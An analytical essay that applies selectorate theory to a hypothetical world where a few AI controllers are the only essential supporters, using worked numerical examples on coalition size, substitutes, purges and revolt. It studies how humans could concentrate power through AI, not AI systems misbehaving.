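# Selectorate theory when most residents fall outside the selectorate

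## The theory's terms and the world assumed here

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of why some rulers look after the people they govern and others do not. It assumes that rulers want to stay in office. Its main claim is that what they do to stay there depends largely on how many supporters they need and how many people could take those supporters' places. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and have used it to explain corruption, taxation, economic growth and how long leaders last.

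The rulers that selectorate theory describes depend on soldiers, officials, taxpayers and sometimes voters. If AI systems did the work of all these people, a ruler might need only the few who control the systems, and most residents would have no say in who rules.

### The four groups

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, describe a country as four nested groups. The residents (N) are everyone who lives under the government. The selectorate (S) consists of the residents who have a say in choosing the leader and a chance of joining the winning coalition. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power, and its members are called essential supporters. The innermost group is the leader, or the leadership. N, S and W also stand for the number of people in each group.

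An outsider is a resident who is not in the selectorate. Outsiders and selectorate members left out of the current leader's coalition both lack its privileges, but the selectorate members might gain them under the next leader.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, give examples from very different kinds of government. In the United States in 1992, the selectorate was every citizen who could vote. Bill Clinton's winning coalition was the roughly 43 percent who voted for him, or perhaps only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could also vote, but Saddam relied on the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power. In April 1199, England had three candidates for the throne, and 197 barons and the pope chose among them. Those 198 people were the selectorate, some part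 of them formed the winning coalition, and everyone else in England was an outsider.

Iraqi voters belong to the selectorate, even though their votes decided nothing, because a citizen of an autocracy with rigged elections still has some chance, however small, of rising into the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say the same of the Soviet Union, where the ruling elite could replace a disloyal insider with almost anyone. For the theory's purposes, then, universal suffrage under a dictator mostly means that the dictator has a large supply of substitutes for coalition members.

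### Goods, challengers and loyalty

Leaders reward their supporters with a mix of private and public goods. Private goods go only to members of the winning coalition and include monopolies, kickbacks, well-paid posts and protection from the law. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit every resident, including those whose support the leader does not need. Most real policies provide some of each; a defence contract, for example, protects the whole country and also enriches the contractor.

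The size of the winning coalition determines whether public or private goods are the better buy for a leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, illustrate this with a leader who has $1000 to spend. She could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in society, or divide it among her supporters. If she needs 10 supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the cash. If she needs 100, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs 50.

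The number of residents does not affect this calculation. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, and a leader with ten essential supporters would still not buy it.

Some public goods also help people organise, including against the government. Free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly are the usual examples. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call them core public goods, though "coordination goods" is more descriptive. A leader who fears an uprising has a reason to withhold them even when they cost almost nothing.

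A leader need only spend enough to match what her supporters could expect from a rival. In the 2002 model, the rival must draw away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than W, and assemble at least W supporters of his own. To do this, he can offer to spend the entire budget on the people who bring him to power, but he can make this offer only for the present. Once in office, he will learn which members of the selectorate he prefers because of friendship or shared ideology, and he will build his permanent coalition from them, leaving out some of the people who brought him to power.

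A supporter who defects therefore gets one large payment and then only a chance of a lasting place in the new leader's coalition. If every member of the selectorate is equally likely to suit the new leader, that chance is W divided by S. The sitting leader has already chosen the supporters who suit her, so she can promise them a lasting place with much more confidence.

If W is 10, a defector has an even chance of keeping a place in the winning coalition under a new leader when the selectorate is 20, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance when it is 10,000. A sensible supporter in the larger selectorate will therefore stay with the current leader for far less money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "loyalty norm" for this tendency of essential supporters to stay loyal for less when W is small relative to S, because a new leader would probably drop them. The word "norm" is slightly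 misleading, since the loyalty doesn't come from custom or moral feeling.

Saddam's Iraq had a tiny coalition and a huge selectorate, conditions under which a leader can keep supporters loyal while spending very little on them. A leader in a democracy has to spend more, because a defector has roughly an even chance of landing in the next coalition and will receive most of what the government provides anyway, since most of it is public goods.

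All of this assumes that members of the selectorate want the same things. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object that who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as how many do. They point to the fast-growing autocracies of East Asia, and later to China and Vietnam, where narrow ruling groups provided public goods that the theory would not predict from a small W. The objection is fair, and it also applies to a world run by a few controllers of AI. A controller who cared about outsiders for their own sake might want to help them whatever the values of W and S.

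### The assumed world

States have so far needed their citizens to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve in the military (Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). Even totalitarian states, the paper notes, need human agents to staff the security apparatus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point: dictators have needed supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI systems that followed the dictator's commands did this work, the dictator would no longer need supporters for it.

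In the world assumed here, AI systems do all the production, administration and policing. An AI controller is a person who can direct, withhold or shut off those systems, and only AI controllers can install or remove a leader. The controllers are therefore the selectorate, the winning coalition is the controllers whose support the leader needs to stay in power, and all other residents are outsiders.

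The theory applies only if there are several controllers. A person who commanded every system alone would have no essential supporters to pay and no rivals to outbid. Several controllers can form factions, which are groups of controllers who act together against other controllers.

Since the definition depends on ability rather than office, a minister who cannot alter what the systems do is an outsider, while a technician who can shut them off is a controller. This departs somewhat from the theory's usual practice of identifying the selectorate from a country's rules. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory as a tool for studying autocracies, questions the usefulness of S and W where formal institutions for changing leaders are absent or do not matter, and this report assumes that they do not matter. Control of the machines instead defines membership of the selectorate, as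 a baron's title did in 1199, but who has that control is harder to tell. Everyone knew who the barons were, whereas controllers may be unsure which of their colleagues could really stop a data centre, and so unsure how large S is.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call revenue that does not depend on residents' willingness to work, such as oil rents and foreign aid, free resources. In the assumed world, the output of AI is a free resource, and the government needs no other revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on AI tokens, compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil income and has little reason to look after its citizens. The comparison is useful but, if anything, too mild, because an oil state still needs people to serve as its police and soldiers.

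Gallagher and Hanson point out that in the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate had only one source of power. They could work less if taxes rose too high, and so deny the ruler revenue. That power is worthless to people whose work nobody needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the possibility of revolt, which can threaten a leader even if she doesn't need outsiders' work. A leader who faces this threat must satisfy a revolution constraint, meaning that her policy must keep outsiders from finding revolt worthwhile. AI policing would presumably make the constraint easier to satisfy, though that is a further claim.

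The assumed world also requires that the controllers still direct the AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) bears on how long a small group could keep its leverage. In its model, an elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays above its baseline, even with unaligned AI, until the AI is nearly independent of what the elite controls. How close any country was to the assumed world in 2026 is a separate factual question.

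Outsiders could have come to be excluded from the selectorate in either of two ways. In one version of the assumed world, most residents have lost the vote. Elections have ended, and the controllers alone openly choose the leader.

In the other version, the mass keeps its vote, but the vote decides nothing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks something like this could happen without a coup. As Qureshi summarises her view, elections, law and the threat of strikes could all continue on paper but stop having much effect, because an elite with powerful AI would no longer need other people even for its largest projects.

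This second version resembles Saddam's Iraq, but its selectorate need not be as large. Iraqi voters belonged to the selectorate because they had some chance of promotion into the coalition. Voters in an AI-run state would belong to it only if a leader could take a controller's access away and give it to one of them. S would then be close to the whole adult population, and the controllers would be as replaceable as Soviet officials. But the leader might be unable to do this, perhaps because the existing controllers guard the credentials and the hardware. In that case the voters would be outsiders, as assumed here, and S would be no larger than if voting had been abolished.

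The surviving elections might still be useful to a faction that wanted outsiders on its side, because it could promise to respect the next result. If voting had ended, the faction would first have to rebuild the elections.

### Three ways of bringing outsiders in

A forum post, *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, applies the theory to AI. It predicts that as AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs, political systems will favour smaller groups and further disenfranchise everyone else. If disenfranchising people means removing them from the selectorate, this prediction conflates a smaller winning coalition, which benefits a leader, with a smaller selectorate, which hurts her. With fewer potential replacements for her supporters, she has to give her supporters more to keep them loyal. The same confusion can arise when people speak of bringing outsiders back in.

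In a country with 20 controllers and a million outsiders, a leader who needs the support of 10 of the controllers might start paying every outsider $500 a month from AI revenue. This is a transfer, a payment that gives its recipients no say in who rules. It could make a great difference to their lives, but it leaves S at 20 and W at 10. If the leader stops paying next year, the outsiders have no vote or office with which to punish her.

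Suppose instead that she opens the controllers' posts to anyone who passes an examination, while still needing the support of only 10 people. This enlarges the selectorate by making outsiders eligible to be essential supporters. The million may see it as a democratic opening, but it badly hurts the ten people whose support she needs, because a defector's chance of a place under the next leader falls from one in two to about one in 100,000. They will now stay loyal for less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that, where the leader needs no more than about half of the selectorate, a larger selectorate reduces what leaders spend on everyone, including spending on public goods. They conclude that leaders most prefer autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections.

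Enlarging the winning coalition means changing the rules so that a leader needs the support of more people. For example, the country might hold honest elections and build its AI systems to stop obeying any leader who loses one. The leader would then need hundreds of thousands of supporters instead of ten. Private goods for that many people would cost too much, so it would make more sense for her to provide public goods, which would leave outsiders better off and the leader worse off.

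Enlarging the coalition could help or hurt the ten existing supporters. Each would get a smaller share of the private goods, but the loyalty norm would weaken and the leader would have to spend more. In the 2002 model, existing supporters lose overall from expansion when the coalition is small, and gain once it has grown past a certain size.

Extending the vote therefore usually enlarges both the selectorate and the winning coalition when elections are honest, but it enlarges the selectorate at most when the leader rigs them.

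In an ordinary democracy, rival parties offer people benefits or a say in return for their support. Factions of controllers do the same, which is called bidding here, when they offer outsiders transfers, public goods or a say in exchange for their support. In the assumed world, bidding has stopped because outsiders' support would not help anyone take or hold power. This raises the questions of whether any faction would gain by enlarging the selectorate or the winning coalition, and what would have to change before factions started bidding again.

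## The basic model with AI controllers as the only essential supporters

The leader has the simplest reason to bring outsiders into the selectorate, because each new substitute reduces what she must pay to keep her existing supporters. The size of that saving can be calculated from a game that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith set out in full. When residents pay no taxes, the game can be solved by hand.

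### The game

The game has infinitely many rounds. In each one, the leader names a coalition of W people and announces how much she will spend on public goods and how much each coalition member will receive in private goods. A challenger makes the same kind of offer to his own coalition, which must include at least one of the leader's supporters. The selectorate then chooses between them. If even one of the leader's supporters backs the challenger, she loses office; otherwise she stays. The winner carries out the promised policy, and everyone learns which W people the winner most wants to keep. The published game also lets residents revolt, but we assume for now that they cannot.

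Each offer has to fit the budget. Someone who spends all the government's revenue satisfies

R + N·r·f(g) = pg + Wz

The left side is revenue. R stands for free resources and the other term for taxes, with each of N residents producing f(g) and paying a share r of it. Production rises with g, the quantity of public goods, because healthy and well-informed people get more done. The right side is spending. A unit of public goods costs p. Each supporter receives z in private goods, so one more unit for each of them costs W, the size of the coalition, which makes W in effect the price of private goods.

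Every resident gets welfare v(g) from public goods g, and coalition members also get u(z) from private goods z. Both functions have diminishing returns. The challenger spends the whole budget, choosing the g and z that give his coalition members the most welfare. B is this maximum welfare.

Since he can promise B for one round only, a defector can count on B now, public goods later, and a W/S chance of private goods later:

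B + (δ/(1−δ))·[v(g\*) + (W/S)·u(z\*)]

The stars mark the policy of a sitting leader. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of welfare next round, and δ/(1−δ) adds up all the rounds after the present one. A supporter who stays loyal is sure of private goods in future, so W/S does not appear in his sum:

v(g) + u(z) + (δ/(1−δ))·[v(g\*) + u(z\*)]

The leader survives if loyalty is worth at least as much as defection. Future public goods appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

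v(g) + u(z) + (δ/(1−δ))·(1 − W/S)·u(z\*) ≥ B

The third term expresses the loyalty norm. It measures the private goods a defector should expect to lose, and it lets the leader offer less than B today and still win. If W equals S, the term is zero and the leader has no advantage over the challenger.

### Taking residents out of the budget

Tax revenue is zero in the assumed world, so the budget becomes R = pg + Wz and the problem no longer depends on N.

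Taxes give even a completely selfish ruler a reason to look after people. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, 10,000 residents pay half of what they produce, f(g) is √g, and a unit of public goods costs 200. A ruler with no supporters to please would still provide about 156 units, which would cost her 31,250 and bring in 62,500 in taxes. (They do not report these figures, which follow from their parameters.) Without taxes, she would provide none. The only public goods left are those that the essential supporters want for themselves, such as clean air, which outsiders would get because the controllers breathe it too.

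The published example uses square roots for both v and u, and with these the rest of the problem has an exact solution. Whatever sum a leader spends, she puts the share W/(W+p) into public goods and p/(W+p) into private goods. Write m for the weight that private goods carry with a supporter who fears losing them:

m = 1 + (δ/(1−δ))·(1 − W/S)

The least that the leader can spend and still survive is then

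R·((W+p)/(W+mp))²

If m is 1, she must spend everything. The further m rises above 1, the more she can keep.

### A worked example

The figures below are new calculations using the published model, with R = 1000, p = 100, δ = 0.5 and no tax revenue. Welfare is a sum of square roots and has no natural unit, so its values are meaningful only when compared with each other.

| Essential supporters (W) | Selectorate (S) | Leader must spend | Leader keeps | Welfare of an essential supporter | Welfare of everyone else |
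|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1000 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 20 | 473 | 527 | 7.2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1000 | 277 | 723 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1000 | 852 | 148 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

In the first row, the leader needs the support of all ten controllers. A defector would be certain of a place under the next leader, so the current leader has to match the challenger's whole offer, and each controller receives about 91 in private goods. Adding ten substitutes cuts the leader's spending by more than half. With 990 substitutes, each controller receives about 25.

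The welfare of the 980 people who enter the selectorate between the second row and the third falls from 0.66 to 0.50, because the leader spends less on everything, including public goods. They gain a chance of a place in the next leader's coalition, but they never benefit from it because the leader never falls in the model's equilibrium.

Outsiders do well only in the last row, where the leader needs 500 supporters and spends 852, including 710 on public goods. An outsider's welfare is then more than five times what it was with ten essential supporters and the same selectorate. A larger selectorate therefore benefits the leader and hurts the controllers, while outsiders gain only from a larger winning coalition.

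The ten original controllers would not welcome a larger coalition either. With a selectorate of 1000, a supporter's welfare falls from 5.5 at W = 10 to about 3.0 at around W = 150. It then rises slowly, but only to 3.3 when everyone in the selectorate is essential. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find the same pattern in their example with taxes, with the low point at W = 377.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

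The results depend heavily on δ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that patient supporters fare worse, because they care more about the future private goods they would risk by defecting. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the leader with ten essential supporters needs to spend only about 39 when S is 20 and 12 when S is 1000. With 500 essential supporters, she must still spend 327. The last three rows stay in the same order, but the gap between a small coalition and a large one becomes much wider.

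A leader divides revenue R in the same proportions however much AI produces, and everyone's welfare grows with the square root of R. If AI made revenue a hundred times larger, outsiders under ten controllers would have a welfare of 5.0 instead of 0.50, which is more than the 2.7 they would have under the large coalition with the original revenue. In this model, outsiders in a very rich oligarchy could live better than the citizens of a poorer democracy, though they would still get a far smaller share of the revenue.

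The formula also assumes, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do, that the leader takes future private goods as given when choosing this round's policy. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) derives a condition under which the leader also considers the loyalty that a lasting policy of private goods would win. Under that condition, the last three spending figures would be 468, 271 and 828, close to the formula's. But outsiders' welfare would fall to about 0.45, 0.26 and 2.4, because the leader would shift the mix of goods further towards private ones.

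The first row of the table depends on what it takes to remove a leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that one defector is enough. Under the 2002 rules of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a challenger must also assemble W supporters of his own, and when W is more than about half of S, the leader's cheapest plan is to keep him from reaching that number. With W and S both at ten, the challenger would need all ten controllers, so the leader could stop him by buying the support of just one, for about 30 of her 1000. The other three rows are the same under both sets of rules.

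The AI controllers' bargaining power could depend partly on the design of an access system that most residents have never heard of. If any one of the ten controllers can shut the systems down, the leader has to satisfy all ten. If transferring the systems to someone else takes all ten, and no one of them can do any harm alone, she can ignore nine, because the tenth can block a transfer.

### How many substitutes a leader would want

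A leader with ten essential supporters would like a larger selectorate, but she has little reason to open it to everyone. In the worked example, she must spend 473 when the selectorate is 20, about 303 when it is 100, 277 when it is 1000, and 274 when it is a million. Expanding it from 20 to 100 saves her about 170, while expanding it from 1000 to a million saves her less than 3.

This qualifies the theory's claim that autocrats most prefer universal suffrage with rigged elections. The claim is true in the model, where adding people to the selectorate is free. But if holding sham elections or screening a million candidates cost anything, a leader who relied only on AI controllers would do better to train just a hundred replacements. Her interest in cheaper supporters would then make no difference to nearly all outsiders.

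The controllers would also have good reason to resist. Increasing the number of eligible people from 20 to 1000 would lower a controller's welfare from 7.2 to 5.5, and under the one-defector rule any one of them could remove the leader before she made the change. She would need to act before they understood what she was doing, or give them a reason to accept it.

The Soviet leadership may have done something like this in the 1920s. In December 1923 it decided to bring 100,000 workers into the Communist Party. Siegelbaum's *Lenin Enrollment* reports that 638,070 people joined in 1924 and 1925, and that membership rose from 446,089 in January 1924 to slightly over a million two years later. The Left Opposition accused Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev of trying to swamp the party with obedient newcomers, which is close to what a leader would do in the model.

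Siegelbaum considers the accusation plausible but says there may also have been other motives. The party called itself the vanguard of the proletariat, but its 1922 census had shown that only 15 percent of its members did manual industrial work, and its leaders seem to have been genuinely alarmed. They also wanted more influence in the factories while they were trying to raise productivity. The recruits proved less pliable than the leaders may have assumed, and more insistent on the interests of their fellow workers. The model excludes this behavior because its new selectorate members care about their own rewards and have no reason to press on anyone else's behalf.

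So the case is weak evidence for the leader's motive. It also shows a risk for any leader who has that motive, since people who join a selectorate as cheap substitutes may not behave as such.

### Whether a controller's place can pass to someone else

The presence of outsiders lets a leader keep controllers' support with smaller rewards only if an outsider could take a controller's place. Whether one could depends on where the controller's power comes from and whether a new leader could transfer it to someone else.

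If a controller's power comes from an office, such as running the operations of a data centre, a new leader can appoint someone else to it. The pool of substitutes is everyone who could do the job, which might be a very large number of people if AI systems handle the technical side.

Shares in the company that owns the systems would be harder to transfer to someone else while courts and company registers still bind the ruler. But a ruler who commands the police could presumably have the register rewritten, and shares would then protect a controller no better than an office would.

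The case is different if the systems obey only people who hold a secret key and no procedure exists for issuing a replacement. Neither a decree nor a new election law would transfer the key. The leader might obtain it by threats, but she couldn't simply appoint a new holder. S is then the number of people with keys, regardless of who is eligible under the constitution.

Controllers would therefore want keys that nobody can reissue. If ten of them held the only ten keys, and any one of them could bring the leader down, they would be in the first row of the table and take the entire budget. The leader would want keys that a successor could give to other people. The two sides would probably fight over whether keys could be reissued long before anyone discussed the vote.

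Replaceability is less attractive to the leader than it first appears, because a system that lets a successor reassign keys would probably let the current leader reassign them too. The basic model rules this out by assuming that her coalition is fixed once she has identified her favourites. Zeilberger points out that this assumption fits many autocracies badly, citing the purges by Stalin and Mao and the rapid turnover in Ethiopia's ruling council, the Derg, in the 1970s.

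If supporters are as unsure of their places under the current leader as under a challenger, they have no reason to prefer her. The third term of the survival condition disappears, and Zeilberger shows that the leader must then match the challenger's offer in full. In the worked example, she would spend all 1000 whether the selectorate had 20 members or a thousand.

Most rulers probably fall in between. Zeilberger thinks that supporters always know a sitting leader somewhat better than a challenger, but can never be certain that she will keep them. We can represent this simply by giving a controller a probability q of holding a place in any future round under the present leader. The term 1 − W/S then becomes q − W/S. With ten essential supporters, a selectorate of 1000 and q at one half, the leader must spend about 479. With a selectorate of only 20 and completely secure supporters, she had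 to spend 473. So if opening the posts to a thousand people halved her supporters' confidence in keeping their own, she would have gained nothing.

The leader needs access to be something that a successor could reassign but that she cannot, or credibly will not. She might try to build this into the AI systems, for instance by making them block any change of access while she is in office. The controllers would have to be able to check that the restriction was real, and they would have strong reason to doubt it.

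All this would be especially difficult for a new ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone learns at once whom a leader favours, but they accept that this really takes years, and that an autocrat's coalition is relatively unstable until then. The first person to lead a group of AI controllers would have no record of keeping supporters on. She would probably have to pay them a lot at first, however many substitutes she had.

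This uncertainty can even benefit the controllers. Zeilberger concludes that members of an inner circle may have reason to permit purges or destabilise their own ranks, since insecurity forces the leader to give them more private goods. In the worked example, with a selectorate of 1000, a controller who is secure for life can expect a total welfare of about 11.0 over all rounds. One who has only a 1 percent chance of a place in each later round can expect about 11.5, because the leader gives so much in the first round. But the model treats a purge only as a loss of private goods. People have often lost their freedom or their lives in real purges, and few controllers would accept that risk for an extra half a unit of welfare.

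### When AI replaces the controllers

So far the leader has needed ten supporters. She would prefer to need fewer, and AI might make this possible, because five people, or one, might become able to direct systems that once took ten.

Suppose the leader could cut the winning coalition from ten to five while the selectorate stayed at 20. Her required spending would fall from 473 to 340. The welfare of each controller who remained would rise from 7.2 to 8.5, while that of the five who lost their places would drop to 0.4. If each controller had an even chance of surviving the cut, each could expect about 4.4 on average, so all ten would want to stop it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude more generally that supporters who do not know where they rank in a leader's affections oppose purges, and that a leader who wants one must present it as already done.

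Their example is Saddam Hussein's meeting with Iraq's leading government figures on 22 July 1979, six days after he became president. He announced that he had discovered a plot and named 68 of its supposed members, one at a time, while armed guards took them out of the room. His regime later executed 22 of them. The men he had not named began to cheer as they realised they were safe.

A leader who controlled the access permissions of AI systems could remove five controllers overnight without armed guards, and they might discover it only when their instructions stopped working. Surprise would be much easier for her than it was for Saddam. It would be much harder if changing the permissions required several controllers to consent, so the controllers would have strong reason to insist on such a rule while they still could.

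If W falls to one and S stays at 20, the leader must spend 266. The one remaining essential supporter has a welfare of 16.4. Everyone else has a welfare of 0.16, because spending on public goods has dropped from 43 to less than 3.

But the selectorate might not stay at 20. If AI took over the controllers' functions completely, the people it displaced could no longer direct or stop anything, and they would no longer be substitutes either. With one essential supporter and a selectorate of two, the leader must spend 447, only slightly less than the 473 she spent when she needed ten supporters out of 20. Outsiders' welfare would still fall from 0.66 to 0.21. A leader who understood this would replace most of her essential supporters with AI but keep some spare people who could replace the last one.

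If the last supporter had no substitute, W and S would both equal one. That supporter could demand the entire budget, and it would be hard to say whether the leader or the supporter ruled.

The final step is from one essential supporter to none. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that dictators now rely on people who can abandon or overthrow them. It includes loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the developments that might, in the extreme, leave almost all power with a single country, company or person. In the worked example, the leader pays out at least a quarter of her revenue as long as one other person can bring her down, but she need not pay anyone once nobody can. The last controller would bear almost all of that loss, since outsiders were by then receiving less than 3 of the 1000 in public goods.

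## The model with outsiders who can revolt

The calculations so far assume that outsiders cannot revolt. In the 2003 version of selectorate theory, only the selectorate chose between the leader and a challenger, so outsiders could only respond by working less. Working less would give them no influence in the assumed world, where the government needs neither their work nor their taxes.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary to the model, which gives residents outside the selectorate another source of power. The revolutionary promises to replace the whole system with a more democratic one, though he may not mean it. He offers public and private goods to half of the residents, excluding the leader's supporters. If the leader survives the challenge from within the selectorate, members of the revolutionary's coalition decide whether to rebel.

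### The revolution constraint

They stay at home if

ρ(g)·[V − v(g)/(1−δ)] ≤ k

The chance that a revolt succeeds is ρ(g). It rises with public goods, g, because these include coordination goods, which help rebels organise. V is the value of everything a rebel expects to receive from the revolutionary's government, and v(g)/(1−δ) is what the same person would get from the present leader's public goods over the same period. The gain from a successful revolt is therefore V − v(g)/(1−δ). Each rebel loses k whether the revolt succeeds or fails.

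Public goods therefore have two opposite effects. They make a revolt more likely to succeed, and they make people less eager to start one.

In the paper's numerical example, there are 10,000 residents, k is 7, and the revolutionary keeps his promise of democracy, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think may be the hardest case for the leader. Their parameters imply a V of about 50.4 and the other figures below.

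| Units of public goods | Chance of success | Gain if the revolt succeeds | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | 25.9 | 3.1 |
| 233 | 35% | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| 340 | 76% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 465 | 96% | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 550 | 99% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Revolt is worth its cost of 7 only when the leader provides between 233 and 465 units of public goods. Since leaders with larger coalitions provide more public goods, this range corresponds to coalitions of between 39 and 662 people. When the coalition is smaller, many residents would like a different system but cannot organise to get one, and when it is larger, they could organise easily but are too content to revolt.

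Every resident in this example belongs to the selectorate, so the potential rebels are selectorate members outside the winning coalition. But the constraint leaves out their chance of joining the coalition later, so it fits people with no such chance at least as well.

The constraint probably makes revolt look easier than it is. It compares a revolt with no revolt, as though each person's decision determined whether one happened. Almost all of the revolutionary's offer is public goods, which people who stayed at home would also enjoy. In the example, someone who let others fight would give up about 0.5 in private goods but avoid losing 7 from fighting. A leader might therefore be safe even when the constraint isn't satisfied.

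### Cutting or expanding public goods

A leader whose preferred policy falls in the dangerous range has to either cut public goods to 233 units, so that a revolt would probably fail, or expand them to 465, so that few people would want to revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these responses contraction and expansion. In their example, the leader cuts public goods if she needs fewer than about 494 supporters and expands them if she needs more.

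The table shows the choice for a leader who needs 300 supporters, again calculated from the published parameters.

| Policy | Units of public goods | Leader keeps | Welfare of an essential supporter | Welfare of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of revolt | 384 | 15,500 | 24.3 | 19.6 |
| Contraction | 233 | 16,400 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Expansion | 465 | 11,700 | 25.3 | 21.6 |

Contraction is expensive in one respect. People produce less when they are less healthy, informed and mobile, and tax revenue falls by more than a fifth. The leader must also compensate her supporters for the public goods they have lost, and each one's private goods rise from about 22 to 48. But the shift to private goods also strengthens the loyalty norm, so her supporters accept a worse deal overall. The leader even keeps slightly more than she would without the threat. (She would not choose this policy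 unprompted, because the model has her take future private goods as given.)

Expansion weakens the loyalty norm, so the leader must spend more to keep her supporters. She chooses expansion only when her coalition is so large that compensating every member with private goods would cost even more.

The two responses also lead to different changes in the coalition. After contraction, supporters are less opposed to a purge because each survivor would gain more from it. Residents outside the coalition have no reason to resist a purge, since they receive the same 233 units whether the leader has 450 supporters or 100.

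After expansion, the leader has to satisfy both a small coalition that wants private goods and potential rebels who can receive only public ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, argue that enlarging the coalition solves this problem, since a large coalition also wants public goods. Leader, supporters and outsiders can then all prefer a larger winning coalition. This is the first case in this report in which a leader might want one, but the benefit to her isn't guaranteed, and in the numerical example she still keeps slightly less as the coalition grows.

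### What automation changes

AI would affect the prize for a successful revolt, the cost of suppressing one and the chance that it succeeds.

The prize grows because free resources are worth much more to ordinary people under a large coalition, whose leader spends most of them on public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that as free resources increase, revolt begins to threaten leaders with smaller coalitions, who must cut public goods further to prevent it. Their simulations suggest that the range of coalition sizes at risk usually extends upward as well, and that leaders respond with contraction over more of that range.

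In the earlier worked example, with revenue of 1000 and no taxes, an outsider can expect a total welfare of about 1.0 over all rounds if the leader needs ten controllers out of a selectorate of 1000. In a country of a million people, a revolution that established a lasting democracy would raise this to about 6.3.

But like the old leader, a revolutionary who captured the AI systems might not need a million people. If he kept his promise for one round and then ruled through ten controllers of his own, the outsiders' gain would fall by half with a discount factor of 0.5, and by nine-tenths with a discount factor of 0.9. A revolt would be worth much less to outsiders if it only replaced the current controllers without changing who was able to control the AI systems.

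Automation also removes the main cost of contraction. A government that depends on taxes loses revenue when it shuts down newspapers, restricts travel or blocks communications, because workers and traders use these too. The leader with 300 supporters lost more than a fifth of her revenue this way. If AI systems produce everything without needing outsiders' communications, the leader loses no revenue and saves whatever the public goods cost her. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that governments with oil or foreign aid have much of this advantage.

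Automated policing would lower a revolt's chance of success at any given level of public goods. The size of the reduction has to be measured, because neither version of the model determines it, but it need not be very large to deter revolt. In the published example, cutting the chance of success by about a third at every level of public goods is enough to deter revolt at every level, even though a revolt at 340 units would still succeed about half the time.

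In the worked example, suppose that an outsider must give up 1.0 to rebel, about as much as she can expect in total under the current leader, and that policing alone determines the chance of success. If revolt were certain to succeed, the leader would have to spend 709 of her 1000 on public goods to prevent it. She would have to spend 467 if the chance were 50 percent and 135 if it were 25 percent. Below about 19 percent, the 25 she would spend anyway to please her controllers is enough.

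Growth in AI revenue could undo some of the effect of better policing. Multiplying revenue by a hundred makes the prize ten times larger, so if the loss from revolting stayed at 1.0, outsiders would find revolt worthwhile at any chance of success above 1.9 percent. But that loss might grow, because richer outsiders have more to lose. If a failed rebel loses everything and a successful one loses nothing, the threshold is about 16 percent at any level of revenue. The effect of revenue growth therefore depends on whether rebels mostly fear a fixed punishment or the loss of a comfortable life.

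These differences stop mattering as the chance of a successful revolt approaches zero. The left side of the constraint then approaches zero too, so any positive cost deters revolt, whatever the prize and however few public goods the leader provides. She chooses the policy she would have chosen if outsiders could not revolt, and outsiders receive only the public goods that the controllers want for themselves.

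Outsiders don't always lose when revolt becomes hopeless, because a leader who had been withholding public goods out of fear could then restore them. In the example with 300 supporters, everyone else's welfare would rise from 15.3 to 19.6. A free press might also return, since it could no longer help anyone overthrow her. With only ten controllers, the leader would have far less to restore, because she would have provided few public goods in the first place.

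### Why an elite might offer the vote

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the leader responds to revolt by adjusting what she provides. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why an elite would go further and give up power when it could pay people not to rebel. They answer that nobody would believe the elite's promise to keep paying.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. Any revolution the poor attempt succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. In some periods it would destroy so much that the poor would gain nothing, and in others it would leave enough to make revolution tempting. The elite knows which kind of period it is in before deciding whether to extend the vote and, if not, how much to redistribute. When there is no threat, it sets taxes at zero and keeps the vote to itself.

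An example shows the problem with the elite's promises. Suppose the most that the elite can transfer to each poor person is $1,000 a year, and that $1 next year is worth 90 cents today. If the poor have the vote, they will choose the full transfer every year, which is worth $10,000 today. Without the vote, they will receive it only in years when they can threaten a revolution. If they can threaten one this year and in an average of one out of ten later years, the transfers are worth $1,900 today. If they can do so in eight out of ten later years, the transfers are worth $8,200.

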